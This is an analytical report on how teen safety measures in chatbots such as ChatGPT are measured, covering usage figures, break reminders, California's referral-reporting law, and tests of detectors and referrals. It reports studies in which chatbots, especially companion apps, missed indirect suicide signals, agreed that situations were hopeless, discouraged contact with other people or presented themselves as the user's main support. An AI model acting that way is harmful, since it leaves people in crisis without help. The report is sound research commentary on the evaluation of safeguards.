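On 7 October 2026, seven weeks after launching the teen version of ChatGPT, OpenAI released its first figures on how teenagers use the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presents them as early progress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

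A low average can hide very heavy use. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT in a day and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes, and the 2% would account for a quarter of the total time. Those heavy users probably matter more to anyone worried about self-harm than the typical teenager checking a chemistry answer, but these figures don't show what they were talking about.

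The average also depends on whom OpenAI counts as a teenager. A count based on stated and estimated ages would miss a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 if the age-prediction system also classifies them as an adult. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking new signals and moves users into the teen version based on them. If the next report shows a different average, part of the difference may come from these reclassified users.

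Reuters took the break reminder figure as an attempt to show that OpenAI's measures were working. Showing that would require knowing how many of the same conversations would have stopped anyway. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), the reminder comes after 90 minutes of use within three hours. By then many teenagers will be close to finishing their homework or going to bed.

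Suppose that, without a reminder, conversations at that point would end at a steady rate. If they would have lasted another seven and a half minutes on average, 49% would have ended within five minutes anyway, so the published figure would mean that the reminder achieved nothing. If they would have lasted another half hour on average, only 15% would have ended that soon, so the same figure would mean that the reminder cut short about a third of conversations.

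The more frequent reminders that OpenAI announced in July 2026 could raise the figure further. If the company counts a conversation as a success when the user stops after any reminder, each new reminder gives the conversation another chance to be counted. If users have a 15% chance of stopping in any five minutes, 39% of conversations with up to three reminders would count as successes even if the reminders had no effect.

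OpenAI could settle the question by withholding reminders from a random tenth of eligible users and comparing how long each group used ChatGPT that evening. The comparison still wouldn't show whether users then opened another chatbot, talked to a parent or went to bed. If a teenager was describing how much she wanted to hurt herself, ending the chat might be the worst possible result, yet the "nearly half" would include it along with chats that ended because the user had finished an essay.

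The same story mentions that users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education, but it doesn't give OpenAI's basis for comparison. The teen version launched on 18 August, so if the comparison was with earlier weeks, the start of the school year would account for at least some of the rise.

### No falling series

Neither OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure nor the teen report, as Reuters describes it, shows flagged conversations falling over time or tracks users who left. Anthropic's and Meta's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic's published test results are scores for Claude's replies and Meta's count of referrals to emergency services comes from Facebook and Instagram.

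To produce a usable series of estimates, OpenAI would have to publish a second estimate, rerun any new method on old conversations, and publish the result whether the number rose or fell.

Steven Adler, who led safety-related research projects and products at OpenAI until late 2024, doubts that companies will do this unprompted. He has called for more disclosure, but he also warns that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quotes this warning and notes that OpenAI put its 65% to 80% reduction in bad replies in the subtitle of its October post.

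OpenAI did also publish the 0.15% figure, which led to unfavorable headlines, so Adler's warning doesn't fit everything in the disclosure. It fits the choice of comparisons better, since OpenAI reported how much its replies had improved but not how many had been bad to begin with. Even if every number is accurate, a company that can measure twenty things and decide afterwards which five to publish will probably publish results that look better than the full set.

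One remedy is to commit to a report before the results are known. OpenAI did this on 30 October 2026, when it promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027. Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news item, says the report will cover the second half of 2026. It quotes OpenAI's promise to address violence prevention, other community safety issues and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The quoted promise doesn't mention suicide or self-harm, though they might come under "other" issues.

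The announcement was mostly about violence. Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may also pause the account of someone whose chats it has ended several times for this reason. Like quiet hours, ending chats and pausing accounts would lower the count of flagged messages even if the user remained just as dangerous. Because OpenAI planned to introduce these measures within weeks, a half-year total in the planned report would also mix months with and without them.

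### What California will count

California has gone further by making reporting compulsory. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Character.AI's invented characters fit the definition closely, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT probably do too.

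As signed, the law requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, beginning on 1 July 2027. Each operator must state how many times it issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions. The office must post the data on its website.

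This will give the public a regular number that companies can't withhold when it looks bad. But the number counts the referrals a chatbot shows, which depends heavily on product design. Suppose 10,000 people each have one conversation about suicide with a chatbot and send four worrying messages in it. A company that shows a referral once per conversation would report 10,000 referrals, and one that shows it after every worrying message would report 40,000. If the second company adopted the first one's design, its count would fall by 75% even if its users said the same things.

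Companies will also have to decide what counts as a referral. Banners are easy to log because the company's own software displays them, but to count helpline suggestions within a chatbot's replies, the company must search the text. The law doesn't specify whether the count should include only Californians, so one operator might report a state total and another a worldwide one.

The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to report the results. They don't have to report the number of users either, and without that number nobody can tell whether referrals fell because fewer people were using the chatbot. Operators can't add this information to the state report voluntarily, because the law limits the report to the listed items. A company that knew how many people had called a helpline after seeing its referral could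 publish that figure only elsewhere.

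## What tests with scripted and simulated users show

Outside researchers can't read a company's logs, but they can test its chatbot by writing messages themselves or by having a second AI model play a user in distress. They decide how many users are in distress, how many of them mention it and how openly (*D*, *s* and *o* in the earlier formula for flags). If two versions of a chatbot then behave differently, the difference comes from the chatbot and its safeguards or from chance, not from the users. Such tests can therefore estimate recall for open and indirect speech (*a* and *b*), and how often a disclosure leads to a referral or an alert.

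### How much detectors miss

The most direct measurements of recall date from October 2025. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on 1,800 messages that language models wrote to resemble texts from patients. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or psychosis. The rest were about things like appointments and insurance.

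A moderation filter that OpenAI offers to developers caught 42% of the crisis messages, some of which involved kinds of crisis it was not designed to find. It caught 68% of the messages about suicide and 70% of those about self-harm. A filter from the chipmaker NVIDIA caught 76% of the crisis messages but also wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones. The third detector came from Verily, the health technology company that paid for the study and employed most of the researchers. It caught 99% and wrongly flagged under 1%. Verily's team built both it and the messages, which may have inflated the detector's score.

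The researchers then used a second set of 794 messages, written by people and selected for the topic of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's filter caught 88% of the crisis messages in this set. Recall therefore depends heavily on how people write. If users switched from the style of the second set to that of the first, this filter would flag nearly a quarter fewer messages about suicide, although neither the filter nor anyone's distress had changed. The rate of false flags also differed between the sets. If one message in 200 described a crisis, 38% of the Verily detector's flags would be correct at the first set's error rates, but only 3% at the second's.

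About 80 of the 900 crisis messages in the first set were ambiguous, and the study gives no separate recall for them. Verily's detector missed only nine crisis messages in all, so it caught at least 71 of the 80, or 89%. But a detector can miss many crisis messages even when users don't reword them. OpenAI's filter missed 523. Even if those included every ambiguous message, it missed at least 443 of the 820 explicit ones, so its recall for explicit messages across all kinds of crisis was at most 46%.

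These were single messages, and nothing in the study shows that ChatGPT's parental alerts use the same filter.

### Hints in longer conversations

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent chatbots in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers, each with an opening message and facts that might come out later. A language model played the teenager. When the chatbot asked about something the teenager had not yet shared, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different answer: a plain one, a partial one, a hint or a denial. They did the same when a chatbot suggested outside help or refused a request. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations. Another model graded the replies on 22 safety criteria.

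In half of the conversations, the chatbot was told that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first, encourage support from other people and avoid fostering emotional dependence. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate stayed at 52% for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk and near 75% for responding to self-harm. A company that published only the overall rate could report a large improvement while teenagers who hinted at suicide got no better help than before.

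Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it, so the 52% is not the share of conversations that chatbots mishandled. With four versions and an independent 17% chance of failing each, a chatbot would fail about half of its scenarios. The 52% also describes chatbots' replies, whereas the number of flagged chats depends on whether a detector identifies the risk.

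The chatbots' saved reasoning, which some models write before they answer, comes closer to measuring recall. When a teenager's opening message contained a detail that clinicians had marked as important, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning 69% of the time and mentioned it without connecting it to any risk another 30% of the time. Later in the conversation, they treated the detail as a concern in their reasoning 89% of the time after a full disclosure and 79% after a partial one.

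If those last two figures were a detector's recall for open and indirect speech, a drop in openness from 75% to 50% would reduce true flags by about 3%, compared with 23% in the earlier worked example. However, a detector that checks every message on a service may be a much smaller model than the chatbot. A partial answer to a direct question is also easier to interpret than an unprompted hint, and the 69% for opening messages is probably a better guide to how models handle such hints. Common Sense Media (2025), an American advocacy group, had already complained of "missed breadcrumbs", warning signs that chatbots passed over while attending to side issues.

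Noticing a risk also did little by itself to prevent failures. Chatbots failed 66% of the time when they missed the risk in their reasoning, and 58% when they noted it but didn't plan every step the situation called for. When they planned every step, they failed 14% of the time. So a company could improve its recall and report more flags without improving many replies. Sometimes a chatbot recognized the risk in its reasoning but deliberately left out a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

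### Referrals after a refusal

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, reported in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. After the first reply without a recommendation, or after the tenth refusal, the scripted user changed the subject to medieval history.

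Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. The researchers also measured persistence, the number of user refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help. It averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in all five pairs. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

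A yearly total of referrals, like the one California will require, can therefore fall because the chatbot changed. A chatbot with a persistence of 8 makes nine referrals in a scripted conversation before the subject changes, one at the start and one after each of eight refusals. A new version with a persistence of 4 would make five, or 44% fewer. Real users rarely refuse help ten times in a row, so the drop would be smaller in practice. A company that counted only its banners might see no drop.

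Lower persistence isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. But chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could keep somebody talking to the chatbot instead of a person. Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies add in their apps, so people using the apps may see different behavior.

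### One product before and after a launch

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of the actual product by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media. The institute first tested ChatGPT in July and August 2026. After OpenAI launched the teen version, testers sent the same messages again from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the messages warranted a crisis resource.

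| Share of replies naming a crisis hotline | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 messages | 33% | 23% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The share of replies that offered any resource, whether a hotline, a particular kind of professional or general medical help, fell from 77% to 74%. That is a difference of about six replies out of 201, which could be chance. The share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT therefore seems to recommend hotlines less and family and other adults more, and whether that is worse depends on the teenager's situation. The institute can't say whether the teen settings caused the change, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds.

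*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the finding, saying its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 over the same period. Both claims could be true. The testers held the messages constant and measured how often ChatGPT named a hotline, while OpenAI's total also depends on how many teenagers use the service and what they write. Even with a drop in the rate from 33% to 23%, the total would rise if the number of conversations warranting a hotline grew by more than 43%. That could happen if the school year brought teenagers back, or if OpenAI identified more of its existing users as minors.

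Unnecessary referrals would also raise the total. The psychiatrists thought none of 30 messages about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. The Youth AI Safety Institute accepts some false alarms, and wants chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures because a miss can be fatal. But it worries that teenagers who see many needless referrals will stop reading them.

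### Alerts that did not arrive

The missing parental alerts described earlier came from an experiment that tested what triggers an alert. Testers used more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before chatting. They played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures.

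OpenAI replied that much of this testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. Before linking accounts, the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult, and this can take several hours. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI says the delay applies only to the first linking, and that it aims to send alerts within an hour once the accounts are connected. The testers stood by their results, saying that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours but others for longer. They also pointed out that OpenAI had added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of their report.

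The dispute depends on how many accounts had finished linking, which the institute hasn't said. If only three had, the absence of alerts would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that works up to 63% of the time. If 13 had, the upper limit would be 21%. Either rate would be poor for explicit disclosures, but a system that worked 63% of the time would still catch most of them.

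The institute believes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Its evidence is that four alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, the first account received one alert three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and another alert three days after that disclosure. After the launch, the second account received both of its alerts within an hour of testing on the topic.

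A simpler explanation is that alerts are rare. The psychiatrists judged that 792 messages on those two accounts warranted a crisis resource, and the system sent about one alert for every 200 of them. If each of 13 new accounts had sent 30 such messages, that rate would produce two alerts on average and none about one time in seven, even if history made no difference. An alert also has to pass both a detector and human reviewers, so when none was sent, the testers couldn't tell which had stopped it.

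If the institute is right, though, recall is lower for a first disclosure than for a later one. A service with many new teenage users would then send few alerts per user in distress, and that rate would rise as the accounts aged. Parents might take the rise as a sign that teenagers were becoming more distressed.

ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. That makes bias against OpenAI less likely, although the group also campaigns for stricter protection of children.

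### Where displaced users might land

When a safeguard drives someone away from ChatGPT, the effect depends on where that person goes. Two studies compared general-purpose chatbots with companion apps such as Character.AI. In one, summarized by HealthDay (2025), Ryan Brewster and colleagues presented 25 chatbots with adolescent health crises in 75 conversations. General chatbots recognized the need for clinical care in 90% of conversations, and companions did so in 40%. General chatbots referred the user to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, compared with 11% for companions. At those rates, if 100 such conversations moved from general chatbots to companions, the number with a referral would fall from 73 to 11, while the general chatbots would have fewer flagged chats.

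Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI ran a larger comparison on the public versions of six products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, describe 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The companions, Replika and three Character.AI characters, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. General chatbots averaged 5.0. Companions also covered crisis referral far less often, at 5.4% against 82.9% for general chatbots.

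With these averages, a real improvement on general chatbots could be canceled out if a modest share of users moved to companion apps. Suppose a safeguard reduced harmful behaviors on general chatbots from 5.0 to 4.0 per conversation, but 9% of users left for companion apps. The average across all users would be back at 5.0. The people in most danger might fare worst. When the simulated user went from thinking about suicide to planning it, Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 harmful behaviors, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

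However, an app's category is only a rough guide to how harmfully it behaves. Among general chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 harmful behaviors, about the same as Replika, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Someone who left ChatGPT for Claude might lose little protection. Character.AI no longer offers open-ended chat to minors, so a teenager would have to pass for an adult to use it.

The harm scores come from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which may favor OpenAI's products. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but that doesn't show how accurately the model applied them. The gap between companion apps and the safest chatbots is probably too wide for grading errors to explain, and Brewster's team found a similar gap a year earlier. Neither study followed real users, so neither shows how many people leave a general chatbot or how many of them choose a companion app.

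### What a simulated user can't do

A simulated user has no reason to leave, feel ashamed or become more careful after learning what sets off a warning. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers kept sending messages about suicide and disordered eating after they received alerts about both. A real 13-year-old whose mother had just received such an alert by email might never mention either subject to ChatGPT again. Nepal and colleagues' script continued through as many as eleven referrals, but a real person might have closed the app after two.

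*SAFE-Teen* comes closest to modeling concealment, because some of its simulated teenagers hint at a problem or deny it. But the researchers assigned those answers to test how chatbots would handle them, so the conversations can't show how many real teenagers would answer that way, or whether an alert would make more of them do so. This limit remains even though clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No actual teenagers checked its messages.

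These tests therefore don't measure *s* or *o*, the two quantities that displacement, concealment and rewording change. A researcher could program a simulated teenager to leave after the second referral, or to speak in hints once told that a parent might get an alert. But the number that left or hinted would only reflect the researcher's guess about what real teenagers do.

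## What users say about leaving, rewording and keeping quiet

If a safeguard discourages someone from telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the harm depends partly on whether they tell a person instead. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for such thoughts, using a standard questionnaire with added questions about chatbots and anonymous online sources. Respondents were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals.

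Respondents who were more willing to tell a chatbot were not detectably more or less willing to tell friends and family or professionals. They were more willing to use anonymous online sources, so someone who gives up on a chatbot may be more likely to try a forum than a therapist. After the researchers adjusted for general willingness to seek help, respondents more inclined to use chatbots were less inclined to turn to friends. But the study measured only intentions, and a sample of 58 could easily miss a weak correlation. It also compared different people, so it can't show what one person would do if the chatbot were no longer an option.

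Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025. Half of them rated sources of help for suicidal thoughts, scoring human professionals two points higher than AI on a seven-point scale. The researchers also asked 511 weekly AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they had gone more or less often since they started using AI for mental health support.

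| | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| In counseling now (172) | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| In counseling only in the past (339) | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| All (511) | 28% | 57% | 14% |

Much of the apparent replacement of therapists by AI in the bottom row comes from people who had already left treatment. Anyone who finished therapy for an unrelated reason after starting to use AI could truthfully answer "less often". Among people still in counseling, more reported an increase than a decrease, but that group excludes anyone who quit therapy because of AI, so it probably understates replacement.

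### What people hide from human helpers

Researchers have studied concealment from therapists for much longer than concealment from chatbots. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which they expected even if they disclosed only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced. Blanchard's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, reports almost the same result for 107 clients, though the two samples may overlap.

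Both studies included only people who had concealed suicidal thoughts, so they don't show how common concealment is. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites earlier work by Blanchard and Farber in which 31% of patients had lied to or misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Life in Mind's *Non disclosing youth* summarizes a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and been in therapy, 39% of whom had never told their clinician about them.

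Blanchard and Farber suspect that many clients have exaggerated or inaccurate ideas about what disclosure leads to. Chatbot users may likewise react to what they think the company does. A teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's might keep quiet because she believes it is.

Some people disclose suicidal thoughts but hold back the details. One woman quoted in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during pregnancy and after birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her plan and intent, because "you don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you". If she treated a chatbot the same way, she would still be talking about suicide, but OpenAI's 0.15% would not include her because it counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.

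Other users leave the conversation. Volunteers interviewed for *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* said that people texting a crisis service often stop replying when asked for their surname or location, which volunteers need to send emergency services. One estimated that about three quarters do, but warned that this was a guess.

How people are asked also affects what they admit. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* cites a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of the denials may have been true, since suicidal thoughts can pass within a day. But if people are generally franker when no one is there to react, they could become less frank with a chatbot that starts to involve other people.

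*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2018) covers patients who attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Researchers searched an American health system's records for such patients and interviewed some of them. One reason patients didn't report suicidal thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). The study can't show how often a "no" is false, because it left out everyone who said no and did not attempt suicide.

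### Whether alerts create the same motive

OpenAI's and Meta's alerts go to a parent or a chosen contact, not to a psychiatric hospital, so the fear of hospitalization that Blanchard and Farber found may be weaker among chatbot users. A survey could test this by asking users whether they would still mention suicidal thoughts if they knew the company might tell someone, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

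The closest study is probably *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 21% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would be available to watch him during a hospital stay.

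Alerts to relatives could matter most to the 62%. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid worrying her mother has a strong reason to stop if it might alert her mother. If the 21% who feared telling a professional also stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, that alone could reduce disclosures by about a fifth. But neither group was asked about alerts, and adults can avoid them by not naming a contact.

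Respondents also ranked six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a human. The researchers converted the rankings to a score from −3 to +3, where positive values meant a preference for the replies offering resources or a human. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

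The people at highest risk were therefore close to neutral on average rather than opposed. Respondents as a whole were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Most wanted a chatbot to recognize a crisis, but they disagreed more about what it should do next. If reluctance to involve others rises with risk, alerts could reduce serious disclosures more than mild ones. However, the scores come from a hypothetical message, and preferences may change in a real crisis.

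The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from doctors' offices. Adolescents interviewed for *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* feared their parents' reactions and said they would be more honest without a parent in the room. Some also withheld information because they didn't know what doctors had to tell parents. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) lists fear that parents will be notified among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from seeking help.

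Supporters of alerts can also point to how often young people keep quiet. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* cites research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behavior had never told their parents. An alert may be the only way such a parent finds out, but it may also reach a parent whom the child had good reason not to tell. Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how many parents respond well and how many teenagers stop writing about self-harm, and the second number is unknown.

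Fear of alerts could also spread to users who never trigger one. In about a third of the TikTok videos analyzed in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, posters presented disclosure as leading to punishment. One in ten videos described hospitalization after an honest disclosure. A teenager who posts about a parental alert could similarly make classmates more guarded, including those whose parents never turned alerts on.

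### Restrictions and interrupted conversations

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi reported what young people say on Reddit about companion chatbots. They used a language model to find posts that teenagers had probably written, and analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They could not verify anyone's age.

Some users supported sensible age limits for younger people and a ban on sexual content, but objected to losing everything else. One said that many teenagers use the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Another had used an app to manage their mental health but, as a minor, no longer could. These posts show that some teenagers felt they had lost a source of support, but not what replaced it or whether their health got worse.

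One user, afraid of being hacked or identified, left after a platform put the account in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan. Individual posts can't show how common such departures are. Researchers have a better chance of counting them when an event affects many users at once, such as Character.AI's closure to minors or the retirement of GPT-4o.

The posts also suggest that people often use indirect language for reasons other than avoiding detection. One user found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly. Another used fictional scenarios because the distance made painful experiences easier to process. People would write this way even without alerts, so to show that a safeguard causes rewording, a company would need to find that indirect language became more common after the safeguard began.

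In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) cite an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted an emotional conversation. The user was left distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang compare this with a therapist ending treatment without notice, which the profession treats as abandonment. They argue that an abrupt refusal can cause shame and discourage people from seeking help again. Their paper is a viewpoint that relies heavily on this one post, and they present their argument as a hypothesis to test.

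Varadarajan and colleagues provide some indirect support. Of their respondents, 81% had received generic or repetitive replies from a chatbot, and 64% of those said a chatbot should not reply that way. People who got such replies more often also reported more bad outcomes after their conversations, after adjusting for how distressed they were. But the question covered all generic replies, including those from a chatbot that had forgotten an earlier conversation, so the findings don't isolate the effect of safety messages.

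### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old public health policy analyst in the NPR report, confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist or family. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up as a therapist named Harry.

ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. According to Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide prevention, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says the chatbot also advised her to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people she loved. Reiley still believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that these tools do not connect people at risk with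 the right kind of help. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognize indirect warning signs and to encourage users to contact someone they trust or a professional.

The case shows that someone can have a therapist, a close family and repeated advice to seek help, and still tell only a chatbot. A company that counted referrals would have recorded its safeguard as working. The case can't show whether Rottenberg would have told a person if ChatGPT had not existed, because some people conceal suicidal thoughts from everyone. It also can't show whether an alert would have brought help in time, or whether the prospect of one would have led her to stop writing to ChatGPT. Trusted Contact did not launch until May 2026, and she would have had to choose to name someone.

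One case also can't show how common such silence is. Her family learned of the conversations only because a friend looked, and a person who recovers after confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to make the news. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2026) estimates that about 8 million young Americans have used a chatbot for mental health advice and that about 5 million of them told nobody about it. Some of those 5 million may still have discussed the same problems with a parent or friend without mentioning the chatbot.

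### Whether crisis referrals lead to help

Critics of crisis referrals object mainly to chatbots that reflexively give a helpline number instead of talking with the user. Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot first acknowledge what the user said, then explain its limits and offer a choice of next steps. Saltz and Leibowicz mention people who avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. A chatbot that refers them to one is suggesting what they came to the chatbot to avoid.

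Supporters reply that a referral takes little effort and might reach someone in danger. Research cited by Ajmani and colleagues found that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but the same paper cites evidence that referrals from search engines do little to increase calls. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, at least 72% thought chatbots should make such suggestions, and the paper elsewhere puts the figure as high as 98%. The reply they ranked highest acknowledged the user and then gave standard crisis resources, and the one they ranked second gave the resources immediately. Like Ni and Yang, many users seem to want a referral to come after some acknowledgment.

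People who approve of the advice don't necessarily follow it. In the same survey, suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional afterwards. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.86, a range that includes a substantial benefit as well as some harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. The suggestions may not have caused that difference, because a user who mentions a close sister gives the chatbot someone to suggest and is also more likely to call her anyway. The result is therefore weak grounds for having chatbots recommend friends instead of helplines.

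The lack of helpline calls among the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed is only limited evidence against referrals. Only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and more than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. Even if all 53 had received a referral, zero calls would be consistent with a true call rate of about 5% at the 95% confidence level. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate called a helpline because of a referral, that would be 12,000 people a week.

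All of these figures rely on what people remember and choose to report. Verifying that someone made contact would require a record from the helpline or clinic. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. Chatbot companies know how often users click on a referral, but they have not published those counts. Clicks would overstate contact if users hang up before a counselor answers, and understate it if they dial the number on another phone.

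Zuromski and colleagues propose that companies and crisis services jointly check whether referred users make contact. They also want to test whether chatbots can find out what is stopping someone from seeking help, which Nepal and colleagues found chatbots rarely ask about. Outside of chatbots, gently questioning a person's reluctance has led more people to use crisis resources. A chatbot that did this well might make fewer referrals but lead more people to call.

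### Who is missing from the surveys

People who hide suicidal thoughts may also avoid surveys about them. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, 84% of the British patients who volunteered had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 44% in a review of earlier studies. The researchers suggest that people willing to disclose were also more willing to take part. For that to explain the whole difference, patients who had told someone would have to have been nearly seven times as likely to volunteer as those who had not.

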